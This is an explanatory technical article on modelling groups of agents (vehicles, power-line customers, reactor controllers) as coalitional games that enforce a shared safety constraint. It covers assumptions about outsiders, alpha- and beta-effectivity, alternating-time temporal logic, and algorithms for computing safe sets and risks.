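# Coalitional games for groups of agents that coordinate to enforce a safety constraint

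## The parts of the model

A coalitional game is a mathematical model that assigns a number to every subset of a group of agents. An agent can be anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, a robot, a company or a computer program. In economics, the number is usually the profit that the agents in the subset could earn by working together. In a safety problem, it measures how safe a shared system would be if the agents in the subset acted to keep it safe and the others did not. The model suits cases where several agents share a road, a network or a stock of equipment, some conditions of the shared system are dangerous, and only some of the agents are willing or able to avoid those conditions.

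### A shared power line

Four agents, A, B, C and D, share a power line rated for 10 units. They normally draw 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, a total of 14, which overloads the line. No agent can draw more than 6 units. Each can throttle itself to 1 unit, the minimum it needs to keep running, and throttling is the safe policy.

The function v gives a group of agents the value 1 if its throttling keeps the line within its rating, and 0 otherwise. If nobody throttles, the load stays at 14 and the line fails, so v is 0 for the empty group. If all four agents throttle, the load is 4 and the line holds, so v is 1 for the full group. For the other fourteen subsets, the load depends on what the agents that do not throttle do. They might carry on at their usual draw, or they might use the capacity that the others have freed.

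### States, actions and policies

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this set-up for machines under software control and illustrates it with four autonomous vehicles on a two-lane stretch of road divided into eight locations. Each vehicle's state is its location, and the joint state lists all four locations, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 joint states. A joint action lists one action for each vehicle. A transition function gives the probability of each next joint state, given the current joint state and joint action. The transitions are probabilistic because vehicles of different makes respond differently to the same command.

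A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In Niu and colleagues' model, a vehicle's policy chooses its action based on the joint state and the time step. This assumes that every vehicle knows where all the others are, which is a strong assumption for real traffic, so anyone who builds such a model should check it early.

The unsafe states are the joint states that the agents must avoid. On the road, these are the 2,416 of the 4,096 joint states in which two vehicles occupy the same location. On the power line, if agents draw whole units between 1 and 6, they are the 1,090 of the 1,296 joint states in which the total exceeds 10. A safety constraint requires that the system never enter an unsafe state, or enter one with at most a stated probability.

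Niu and colleagues also assume that a system cannot leave an unsafe state, so the last state of a run shows whether the whole run was safe. The assumption fits a collision but not an overloaded power line, where an engineer can reset the breaker. To count every overload as a failure anyway, the modeller can add a state called "tripped" that has no exit.

### Coalitions and their values

A coalition is a subset of the agents that choose their actions together to keep the system safe. All other agents are outsiders. An outsider may be malicious, but it may also be badly informed or controlled by someone who never agreed to coordinate.

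There are two common ways to define the safe policy. Niu and colleagues define it by its result, as the policy that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The other way is to forbid certain actions. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) does this with a function that lists the forbidden actions for each agent in each state, always leaving at least one action legal. Restricting the function to a coalition empties the list for everyone outside it. On the power line, the prohibition would be "draw no more than 1 unit", and it would bind only the members. A minimising policy is the best the coalition can do, but computing it requires a model of the whole system. Outsiders and inspectors can check a prohibition more easily, though it may be stricter than necessary in some states and too lax in others.

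The characteristic function v gives each coalition its value. One natural choice is

v(S) = 1 − p(S),

where p(S) is the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state when coalition S follows its safe policy and the outsiders behave as the modeller has assumed. A coalition that brings the probability of a collision down to 0.02 has the value 0.98. (The utility function of Niu and colleagues runs the other way. It is built from the probability of failure, so adding members can only lower it or leave it unchanged.)

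Often a yes or no is enough. In a simple game, every coalition has the value 1 or 0, and a coalition with the value 1 is sufficient. To turn probabilities into a simple game, the modeller sets a tolerance. The coalition just described is sufficient at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. A simple game does not distinguish a coalition that barely meets the tolerance from one that almost eliminates the danger, since both have the value 1.

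Cooperative game theory sets the value of the empty coalition at 0. If a system stays safe 30% of the time when nobody makes any effort, however, the formula gives the empty coalition a value of 0.3. The modeller should then subtract 0.3 from every value, so that v measures the improvement that a coalition brings. In a simple game, the corresponding case is a system that is safe without any effort, so no coalition can make it safer.

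### Where the ideas come from

The characteristic function comes from cooperative game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The theory assumes that agents can make binding agreements, and studies what each group could obtain and how its members might divide it. A central concept is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone.

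Simple games are closely connected with voting, where a coalition either has the votes to pass a motion or lacks them. Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of a voter's power in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in the early 1960s while analysing the county board of Nassau County, New York. It is now known as the Banzhaf index. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a competing measure in 1954, now known as the Shapley-Shubik index, which is a form of the Shapley value. Both indices can also measure how much one agent's compliance matters to safety.

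Unlike in majority voting, where two coalitions with no members in common cannot both win, two such coalitions can each be able to keep a system safe. For example, if either of two workers could close a valve on the same leaking pipe, each worker alone has the value 1, and the pair also has the value 1, not 2. Much of cooperative game theory assumes that merged coalitions are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so a theorem that relies on this assumption may fail for a safety game.

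The question of compliance came from computer science. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) proposed that designers give artificial agents something like traffic rules, so that the agents would not need to negotiate at every encounter. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), they worked out the case in which designers settle the laws in advance and applied it to mobile robots.

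*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, each of which wants to reach the other's corner. If they meet on a square, they collide and earn nothing. Neither agent can be certain of avoiding a collision without a social law, but both arrive under a law that permits only clockwise moves. Both must obey it to benefit, because if one moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they can enter the same square on the first move.

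Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the early theory of social laws assumed agents would obey the law the designer supplied, an assumption that becomes doubtful when each agent has a different designer. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) contains a similar objection, that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everybody else keeps. The matter is still open, and *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) lists the effect of non-compliance among the basic questions about social laws.

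### Design and inquiry

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) treats non-compliance as a question about coalitions. In the paper, a normative system is a set of prohibitions on what agents may do. An agent might not comply because a message failed and it never learned of the rule, because it sees no advantage in obeying, or because it is something like a computer virus, which disobeys deliberately but serves no rational interest. Incentives and penalties help with some of these cases, but suitable incentives do not always exist, and in a large open system violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose. It is therefore useful to know in advance which agents' compliance the system depends on.

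Their illustration has four conference guests who share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Guest a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. The rule is that a guest who holds everything it needs must release it all at its next turn, and the aim is that every guest gets what it needs again and again. If a ignores the rule, it can keep the printer for ever, and b will never be able to work however well c and d behave. No coalition without a can suffice, and the same reasoning applies to b. (The aim here is a recurring benefit rather than the avoidance of a danger. The logic that Ågotnes and colleagues use can express either kind.)

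In this design use of the model, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the designer wants to know who must comply. For example, an operator about to install throttling devices on the power line might want to know which of the four customers have to accept one.

After a failure, an investigator wants to know who would have helped by acting differently. Niu and colleagues built their model for this purpose and tried it on driving-simulator reconstructions of three crashes from the files of the United States road-safety agency. In one of them, a car made a U-turn and collided with a car travelling in the opposite lane. The method takes a moment from the record and lets a coalition switch to the safe policy at that moment, while the outsiders repeat the actions they actually took. Everyone acts safely from the next moment on, so the calculation isolates the effect of what the outsiders did at that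 one moment.

The two uses share their definitions but need different information. An investigator has a record of what the outsiders did, while a designer has to assume what they will do in situations that have not yet arisen. A finding from an inquiry is therefore weak support for a design. For example, if one driver could have prevented a particular crash by braking, it does not follow that this driver's good conduct is enough to keep the road safe.

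### The difference from safe multi-agent learning

The larger field of safe multi-agent reinforcement learning also deals with groups of agents under safety constraints. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit, where cost stands for damage or danger. A limit on expected cost is looser than a ban on unsafe states, since low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones in the average.

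With several agents, the search usually covers all of their policies. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require the constraint to hold at every step. Their algorithm improves every agent's policy, one at a time, until no agent can do better alone without breaking the shared constraint. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, train a team to stay within a common cost budget. Each agent predicts danger and, when the predicted risk is high enough, uses a shared board to tell the others its position, its intention and whether it will yield. On a family of speed-control tasks, the mean cost peaked at 231 during training and was 12.3 in the final evaluation. Every team member ran the trained policy, so the experiment does not cover teams that include, for example, a robot from another manufacturer that neither posts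 messages nor reads them.

In the terms of a coalitional game, this work concentrates on the coalition of all agents. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the standard formulation assumes that at least one policy satisfies the constraints. For a team, this means assuming that all the agents together can satisfy them. A coalitional model adds the values of the other coalitions, of which there are fifteen for four agents. However, the function v contains no term for performance, so four throttled agents on the power line count as a complete success, although they may be getting very little done.

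In work on safe learning, Li and Azizan stress that a state can satisfy the constraint now even though no joint policy can keep the system safe from then on. For example, two cars a metre apart at high speed have not yet collided, but neither may be able to prevent a collision. In both approaches, even the coalition of all agents has value 0 from such a state. A coalition's value is therefore always defined for a particular starting state or a stated set of starting states.

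### Building a model, step by step

The order of the steps matters, because each one uses the choices made before it.

1. List the agents. Devices that always act under one controller count as one agent, since they will comply or fail to comply together.
2. Describe the joint states, the actions open to each agent, and how the next state depends on them. Note what each agent can observe.
3. Mark the unsafe states. Choose the starting states, the length of time that the constraint has to cover, and the probability of failure that is tolerable, which may be zero.
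4. State what outsiders do when a coalition adopts the safe policy. This choice can change the value of a coalition from 1 to 0 while everything else stays the same.
5. Specify the safe policy for each coalition, either as the policy that minimises the probability of failure or as a list of prohibitions.
6. Calculate v for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all agents before any other. If the empty coalition already suffices, no agreement is necessary. If all the agents together do not suffice, and a larger coalition is never worse than a smaller one, no choice of members will help, and the remedy has to be a change to the system itself, such as a thicker cable.
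7. Calculate the values in between. A designer then looks for the sufficient coalitions and checks whether their members would join and stay, while an investigator compares the values to see whose action made a difference.

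## Deciding how the agents outside the coalition behave

In the power line example, the assumption about outsiders determines whether throttling one agent is enough or three must be throttled. Modellers commonly choose among four assumptions. The fixed-action assumption is that outsiders repeat the actions they took or were expected to take. The fixed-policy assumption is that they keep their decision rule, so their actions change with the situation. The worst-case assumption is that they may do anything open to them, including what is worst for safety. The fourth assumption is that they act in their own interests.

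### The power line under three assumptions

A, B, C and D usually draw 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, a throttled agent draws 1, and the line can carry 10.

With fixed actions, the outsiders stay at their usual draw, and the coalition has to save 4 of the 14 units. A can save 4 by throttling, so it can meet the constraint alone. B can save 3, C can save 2 and D can save 1, so B needs either C or D, but C and D together save only 3.

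As an example of a fixed policy, suppose every outsider draws the usual amount if nobody throttles and 1 unit more if anybody does. When A throttles alone, the load is now 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13. Adding B lowers it to 9 and adding C instead lowers it to 10, but adding D instead lowers it only to 11. A coalition without A needs all three of the others. A small coalition can even raise the load under this rule. If D throttles alone, it saves 1 unit but the other three each draw 1 unit more, so the load rises from 14 to 16.

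In the worst case, every outsider draws its maximum of 6 units. Two throttled agents and two outsiders then draw 14 units in total, while three throttled agents and one outsider draw 9. Guaranteeing the safety constraint therefore takes at least three of the four agents, and any three are enough.

| Assumption | Each outsider draws | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Sufficient coalitions, out of 16 |
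|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | its usual amount | {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} | 11 |
| Fixed policy | 1 unit more than usual | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C, D} | 7 |
| Worst case | 6 units | any three agents | 5 |

The assumption about outsiders also changes how much each agent matters. If the outsiders' actions are fixed, A can protect the line alone, but in the worst case A is worth no more than D. A coalition that can protect the line in the worst case can also do so under the other two assumptions, because it can handle any draw the outsiders could make.

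### Fixed actions and fixed policies

The fixed-action assumption requires only a record or forecast of what the outsiders do, not a theory of their behavior. It is reasonable when they have no time to respond or cannot see what the coalition is doing. For example, a driver who needs a second to react cannot yet respond to something that happened half a second ago, and a pump on a timer runs the same way whatever the coalition does. The assumption therefore suits the crash investigations of Niu and colleagues, which hold the outsiders to their recorded actions for only one moment.

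Over longer periods, replaying the record can produce scenes that would never occur. If a coalition's car waits where another car drove through in the record, the replay counts a collision, although the other driver would have seen the waiting car and braked. Assuming that outsiders repeat their recorded behavior makes the coalition look worse than it is in this case. In the power line example, the same assumption makes the coalition look better than it is, because outsiders would take up some of the capacity it frees.

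Under the fixed-policy assumption, the modeller treats the outsiders as part of the environment and builds their policy into the transition function. The coalition then plans around that policy. This suits people with settled habits and software that nobody is updating. However, the modeller has to know how the outsiders would act even in situations that arise only because of the coalition's new behaviour. Records from before the coalition existed may contain no such situations.

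### The ring-road experiment

An experiment with real cars shows how much outsiders' actions can change while their habits stay the same. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a circular single-lane track 260 metres around and controlled one car's speed. Earlier experiments had shown that ordinary driving on such a ring produces stop-and-go waves, even without a bottleneck or lane changes.

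University of Arizona employees drove the other cars. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from deliberately smoothing out the waves. The drivers knew one car would switch between manual and autonomous driving, but the researchers asked them not to guess which mode it was in.

At the start of each run, the cars were evenly spaced and the special car drove like the rest. A wave formed every time, and the researchers let the unsteady traffic continue for at least 45 seconds. The special car then began to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing down only when the gap ahead became too short. In run A, software controlled the car at a speed the researchers set. In run B, a trained human driver controlled it. In run C, the software estimated the traffic's average from the car's own speed over the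 previous 38 seconds.

| Run | Cars | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 3.31 → 0.64 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B | 21 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C | 22 | 3.85 → 1.74 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

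The figures are averages over all the cars. The first number in each pair comes from the period when the wave appeared, and the second from the best period under control. Using the best period favors runs A and B, because the researchers tried several speeds in them.

A fixed-action model would have predicted almost none of this reduction. If the other twenty cars in run A had repeated their recorded movements, the special car could have eliminated only its own hard braking, which would be roughly a twenty-first of the total if all the cars braked equally often. The measured reduction was 98.6%. The other drivers still followed the car ahead and closed gaps, but the car ahead now moved steadily, and this effect passed from car to car round the ring.

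The other drivers' habits seem to have stayed the same. When the special driver in run B went back to ordinary driving, hard braking returned to 9.43 events per vehicle per kilometre, almost exactly its earlier level. If the others had learned to drive more smoothly, some of the improvement should have lasted. But the instructions helped keep their habits constant, so the experiment is weaker evidence about drivers who are free to change them.

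The result also depended on the chosen speed. When the researchers raised the set speed in run A from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, the special car drove faster than the traffic could sustain, a wave returned, and hard braking rose from 0.12 to 2.50 events. Hard braking is also only an indirect measure of danger, since Stern and colleagues did not estimate the probability of a collision.

On an open road, the effect fades with distance. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied one controlled car in the morning rush hour on a four-lane motorway near Nashville. In the wave they analysed, the variance of speeds was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind it than among the cars ahead. The oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and over 1,400 metres on each side, the variance was 5% higher behind the car than ahead.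 No car on a 260-metre ring is ever 600 metres from the controlled car, so a coalition's value measured on the ring cannot be assumed to hold on a motorway.

### The worst case

A worst-case result does not depend on the outsiders' habits or motives, so it still holds if they change their minds, install new software or turn hostile. The safety module in the controller that Hayat and colleagues built uses this assumption about the car in front. It calculates the highest speed from which the controlled car can still stop in time, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stands still:

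v_safe = √( 2a · (h − s₀ + u²/(2b)) ).

Here h is the gap to the leader, s₀ a safety distance, u the leader's speed, and a and b the hardest braking the controlled car and the leader can manage. With a gap of 30 metres, a safety distance of 5 metres, a leader travelling at 20 metres per second, and braking of at most 6 metres per second squared for both cars, the limit is about 26.5 metres per second. If the leader can in fact brake at 9 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 23.8, and a car travelling at 25 metres per second is no longer safe.

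The example shows that a worst case covers only the actions the modeller listed. The guarantee depends on the figure for the leader's brakes and on no car cutting in unsafely from another lane.

The worst-case assumption can also be too severe to be useful. If outsiders on a road may steer straight at other cars, perhaps only a coalition of all the drivers can rule out a collision, and the model then gives no basis for choosing between smaller coalitions. Hayat and colleagues therefore used it for only part of their controller. Another part, which keeps the ride smooth, assumes that a braking leader will keep braking at the same rate. The car applies the lowest acceleration set by any part of the controller, so the milder assumption never overrides the worst-case limit.

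### Who moves first

Even in the worst case, what the coalition can guarantee depends on whether it has to act before it knows what the outsiders are doing. Suppose two cars, one in the coalition and one outside it, are each about to enter one of two lanes, and they collide if they choose the same one. If the coalition can see which lane the outsider has taken, it takes the other and is safe. If it has to commit first, the outsider may follow it into either lane, so neither lane is safe.

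Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg introduced the terms for this difference. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, announced most of the results, and Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, proved them. Applied to safety, the definitions are:

- A coalition is alpha-effective for safety if it has one strategy that keeps the system safe against everything the outsiders can do.
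- A coalition is beta-effective for safety if, for each thing the outsiders can do, it has some strategy that keeps the system safe. It may need a different strategy each time.

Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, since a strategy that works against everything the outsiders might do also works against each of their strategies individually. The car choosing a lane is beta-effective but not alpha-effective. On the power line the two coincide, because throttling is the coalition's best response however much power the outsiders draw. Guaranteeing a level of safety under the worst-case assumption requires alpha-effectivity.

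The coalition can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose its lane. It then avoids the outsider with probability 1/2, whichever lane the outsider takes. This works only if the outsider cannot see the result of the toss before moving. The coalition can then enforce a safety constraint that tolerates a 50% chance of failure, but still not one that tolerates no risk.

Aumann's definitions allow such randomising and require each member of the coalition to receive a stated payoff. Aumann noted that the two kinds of effectivity always agree in two-player games, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the lane example, if the outsider also tosses a coin, and the coalition knows this but cannot see the result, the coalition can again achieve at most 1/2. The theorem also applies to larger groups when safety is a single probability and each side can randomise as a unit, but not when each member demands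 its own level of safety. Aumann gives a three-player game in which two members facing one outsider are beta-effective for a payoff of zero each but not alpha-effective, even though they can randomise together.

Beta-effectivity is the right notion for a safety model only if the coalition's members can observe the outsiders and respond before any harm is done. Aumann suspected that it might prove the more significant idea because it gives the right account of endlessly repeated games, where players can retaliate later. His argument does not transfer well to safety because it concerns average payoffs over infinitely many rounds, which a few bad rounds do not change, whereas a single collision violates a constraint against collisions.

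### Stating the guarantee in logic

Logicians have developed languages in which "this coalition can keep the system safe" is a formula that a computer can check. *Beyond Ability* (2026), for example, builds on an effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can enforce. Under its definition, which is again alpha-effectivity, a coalition can enforce a set X if its members have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X regardless of how the others act.

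With effectivity functions of this kind, if one coalition can enforce X and another with no members in common can enforce Y, then together they can enforce an outcome in both X and Y. Every coalition can enforce the set of all outcomes, so adding members never destroys a guarantee as long as the larger coalition is free to choose its joint strategy, which it may not be if it is bound by a list of prohibitions.

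Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* formalizes the idea as coalition logic. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C is effective for φ, a statement about the outcome. In a system that moves in steps, [C]safe means that C can ensure the next state is safe. This may be too weak for the two cars a metre apart at high speed, which can be safe at the next step and still be bound to collide later.

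Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, extends the claim over time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, write

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ □ safe

for the claim that the members of C have strategies that keep the system in safe states for ever, whatever the others do. The double brackets name the coalition, and the box means "always". *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) describes coalition logic as essentially the part of ATL that looks one step ahead.

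A formula of this kind is true at a state if the coalition wins a game that starts there. In each round, one player chooses moves for all members of C, then an opponent chooses moves for all other agents. The coalition wins if the system never leaves the safe states. Strategies may depend on the whole history so far but not on chance, so the car that must choose a lane first cannot satisfy the formula by tossing a coin.

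A railway crossing described by Alur and colleagues illustrates this reading. A train outside the gate may request entry, and a controller may grant, refuse or delay the request. Once the train has permission, it may enter or give up the permission. Suppose safety means the train stays outside the gate. At the start, the controller can secure this alone by never granting a request, and so can the train by never entering. After the controller has granted permission, the next move is the train's, so only the train can secure safety. The coalition {controller} therefore suffices in one state but not in another, under the same rules.

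For the empty coalition, the formula means that the system stays safe whatever the agents do. For the coalition of all agents, it means that at least one course of joint action keeps the system safe. Claims about different coalitions are easy to confuse in practice. Alur and colleagues cite a check of a computer memory protocol that was meant to show that no processor could be permanently locked out of a memory cell. The older notation could express only that a processor would get access if all the processors cooperated, whereas the ATL version requires that it can get access no matter what the others do.

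Alur and colleagues also show why a modeller may not be able to tell from a record of past behaviour who has the advantage of moving second. In their example, a process sets one switch and its environment sets another. In one version, the environment acts without seeing the process's current move, and in the other it can respond to that move within the same step. Exactly the same sequences of states can occur in both versions, but only in the second can the environment ensure that the two switches always match. The modeller therefore has to find out what each agent can see before it moves.

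### Outsiders with interests of their own

Many agents outside the coalition neither act out of habit nor try to harm it. The modeller can instead assume that they act in their own interest, but must then specify what they want. This can matter as much as the choice between assuming habitual and hostile behaviour.

Suppose every outsider on the power line wants as much power as it can get. If an overload does not harm it, perhaps because it has a battery, it draws 6 units, and the result is the same as in the worst case. If an overload cuts everybody off, it has a reason to hold back. When two agents throttle, 8 units remain for the two outsiders. The outsiders are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own draw alone, only when they use exactly those 8 units. Any two agents are then enough to enforce the constraint, provided the outsiders reach an equilibrium. They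 may not reach it at once, since each may take 6 units expecting the other to take only 2.

With only one throttled agent, self-interest can lead the three outsiders to either of two equilibria. They might share the remaining 9 units and keep the line running, or they might all draw 6. In the second case, none of them can save the line by cutting back alone, so none has a reason to. The modeller has to specify which equilibrium the outsiders will reach.

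The agents' usual behaviour is a check on the assumption. At the usual total of 14 units, A could bring the line back within its rating by throttling, and would then have 1 unit instead of none. If A does not throttle, either its goals differ from those in the model or it does not know how much the others are drawing.

A coalition may also try to influence outsiders by promising rewards or threatening penalties. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025, preliminary) studies how much influence this gives the coalition when no outside authority enforces agreements. In the paper's model, the coalition bargains repeatedly and can revise its plans, which weakens its threats. If it renegotiates in every period, it will abandon a punishment that no longer suits its members. Under certain conditions on the game, outsiders then do only what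 is best for them in the current period.

Direct payments still work if they arrive before the next renegotiation. In Miller and Watson's model of climate agreements, members pay countries outside the coalition to cut their emissions. Because of these payments, the outside countries cut more than the members do, and the members still end up better off. Longer-term rewards and punishments become more effective as renegotiation becomes rarer. In the power line example, a coalition that reviews its plans every month should therefore not rely on the threat of a penalty next year to make C throttle. It could instead pay C for each day that C throttles, and the model should then include the payment in C's payoff.

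The outsiders might also coordinate among themselves, which calls for a model with several coalitions.

### How a wrong assumption shows up

If an assumption about the outsiders is too optimistic, their measured behaviour will differ from what was predicted. Suppose the operator of the power line relies on the fixed-action assumption and throttles only A. The model predicts a load of 10, but the measured load is 13. Separate readings for each agent show that A is drawing 1 unit, as planned, while the outsiders are drawing 12 instead of 9. The operator can therefore tell that the assumption about the outsiders was wrong, which the total load alone would not have shown.

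A wrong assumption about another agent can keep a controller from getting the measurement that would correct it. Hayat and colleagues designed for this problem in a car whose sensor can lose track of the car in front. When that happens, their controller gradually increases the assumed gap, so that the car speeds up and closes in on whatever is ahead. If the controller instead assumed that the leader kept its last measured speed and distance, and that speed was too low, the car might settle at a speed below that of the traffic and fall so far back that its radar could not find the leader again.

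An assumption that is too pessimistic causes no failure, so it can go unnoticed for years. If B, C and D throttle because of a worst-case calculation while A keeps to its usual 5 units, the load is 8 and 2 units go unused every day. The assumed worst case may also be too mild. If A installs equipment that can draw 8 units, the load can reach 11 even with B, C and D throttling. The operator should therefore check periodically whether the list of possible actions is still complete.

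It also helps to check how wrong an assumption about the outsiders can be before a coalition stops being sufficient. Both {A, B} and {A, C} prevent an overload if each outsider draws 1 unit more than usual. But the line can take 3 extra units from C and D when A and B are throttled, and only 2 from B and D when A and C are throttled, so the expected increase leaves {A, C} with no margin. An operator who is unsure of the outsiders' rule therefore has good reason to prefer {A, B}.

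## Computing a coalition's safe policy and what it achieves

The calculation depends on what the modeller assumes about outsiders and on whether the coalition's members plan for themselves. If outsiders may do anything, the modeller computes the states from which the coalition can keep the system safe forever. If outsiders' behaviour is known, the modeller computes the lowest probability of failure the coalition can achieve. If the members follow a written rule instead of planning for themselves, the modeller checks what that rule prevents.

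### The worst case: shrinking the safe set

1. Let W be the set of all safe states.
2. For each state in W, look for a joint action of the coalition that keeps the next state in W whatever the outsiders do.
3. Remove from W every state that has no such action.
4. If step 3 removed anything, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the number of states is finite, the procedure always ends, because W can only shrink. The coalition can guarantee safety from exactly the states that remain in W. In each of these states, its safe policy is to take an action found in the last round. The policy depends only on the current state, so the members do not need to remember the past.

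As an example, take a chemical reactor with five states, of which only "burst" is unsafe. One agent controls the cooling and another controls the feed. The next state is as follows:

| Current state | Cooling on, low feed | Cooling on, high feed | Cooling off, any feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | cold | cold | warm |
| Warm | cold | warm | hot |
| Hot | warm | critical | critical |
| Critical | hot | burst | burst |
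| Burst | burst | burst | burst |

Suppose the cooling agent is the only member of the coalition. W starts as {cold, warm, hot, critical}. A high feed bursts a critical reactor even with the cooling on, so the first round removes "critical" from W. The second round removes "hot", because a high feed takes the reactor from there to "critical". The third round removes nothing, because with the cooling on, a cold reactor stays cold and a warm one gets no warmer. The cooling agent can therefore guarantee safety only from "cold" and "warm".

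With only the feed agent, W ends up empty because the temperature rises at every step without cooling. With both agents, W keeps all four safe states. A reactor that starts warm therefore needs only the cooling agent, but one that starts hot needs both.

Step 2 tests for alpha-effectivity. If the members can see the outsiders' move before they choose, the modeller can instead look for a suitable reply to each move.

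Computers also use this iteration to check the ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ □ safe. When every agent knows the full state, checking an ATL formula is PTIME-complete and takes time proportional to m · l, where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula (Wu, Wang and Xie, 2011, *A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems*).

The number m can be large because it counts every joint action in every state. If each vehicle has three actions, the road with eight locations and four vehicles has 4,096 × 81 = 331,776 transitions. Each further vehicle multiplies that number by 24, so ten vehicles have about 63 trillion. Alur and colleagues make the same point about software, where the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the system's description.

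*Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) shows that checking takes time polynomial in the number of agents if the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action, not on which agents they are. The power line meets this condition because whether it trips depends only on how many agents draw each amount. Four agents that each draw between 1 and 6 units have 1,296 joint actions but only 126 combinations of counts, and twenty agents have about 3.7 quadrillion joint actions but only 53,130 combinations. The rules may still treat agents differently, so an operator can throttle A without throttling D.

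The agent-by-agent method of Li and Azizan also saves time, but it can miss states from which the team could stay safe. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a ledge and can stop only if both brake. If both plan to keep walking, neither can improve the plan by changing only its own actions, so the method may return that plan even though braking together would be safe. A coalition's value computed this way may therefore be too low.

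### Probabilities: working backwards

When the outsiders' behaviour is known, the modeller can calculate the coalition's smallest possible risk by starting at the end and working backwards. Let R_t(s) be the least probability of reaching an unsafe state within t steps from state s. For an unsafe state it is always 1. For a safe state,

R₀(s) = 0,

R_t(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · R_{t−1}(s′).

Here a ranges over the coalition's joint actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the outsiders' behaviour. For each joint action, the modeller averages the remaining risk over the possible next states, then chooses the action with the lowest average. The safe policy records this choice for every state and every t. The best action can depend on how much time is left, so the members must also track the time. If the constraint covers T steps from a starting state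 s₀, the coalition's value is 1 − R_T(s₀).

In one example, two cars are approaching a junction and will collide unless at least one stops. Each car has two chances to brake, and each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1. Once a car stops, it stays stopped. A car outside the coalition never brakes.

The state records how many chances remain and which cars have stopped. Once either car has stopped, the risk is 0. Let r_t be the risk when both cars are still moving with t chances left, so r₀ = 1. If only car 1 acts safely,

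r₁ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

r₂ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01.

If both cars act safely, both are still moving after one chance only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Then r₁ = 0.01 and r₂ = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The values are 0 for the empty coalition, 0.99 for either car alone and 0.9999 for both. Either car alone is enough if the tolerable risk is 0.05, but both must take part if it is 0.001.

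Niu and colleagues use a similar recursion, but theirs minimizes over the later actions of all agents, including the outsiders. This suits their crash inquiries but gives the wrong answer for a coalition whose outsiders never change their behavior. If car 1 is the only member, then in the calculation only car 1 brakes at the first chance, but both cars brake at the second. This gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a tenth of the true figure. Anyone who adapts the formula for design has to restrict the minimum to the members' actions.

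The table of risks grows as fast as the number of transitions. Niu and colleagues propose approximating an agent's risk using only the agents within k links of it, in a graph that links agents that affect each other directly. If the influence of distant agents shrinks by a factor γ with each link, the error is at most c · γᵏ⁺¹ for some constant c. But the bound is useless if a collision anywhere on the network counts as unsafe, because a crash between two distant cars then raises the risk from 0 to 1. The modeller therefore has to define danger separately for each neighbourhood.

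### Prescribed rules: deleting transitions

A coalition's written rule may not be its best available policy, so the modeller has to calculate what the rule itself achieves. The system can be represented as a graph in which each transition is labelled with the agent that makes it, an approach Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak trace to Ågotnes and colleagues. With this representation, the calculation has four steps.

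1. Draw the states and label each transition with its agent.
2. Mark the transitions that the rule forbids.
3. Delete the marked transitions that belong to members of the coalition. Keep all the others, including the outsiders' forbidden ones.
4. Look for a path from the starting state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the coalition has value 1.

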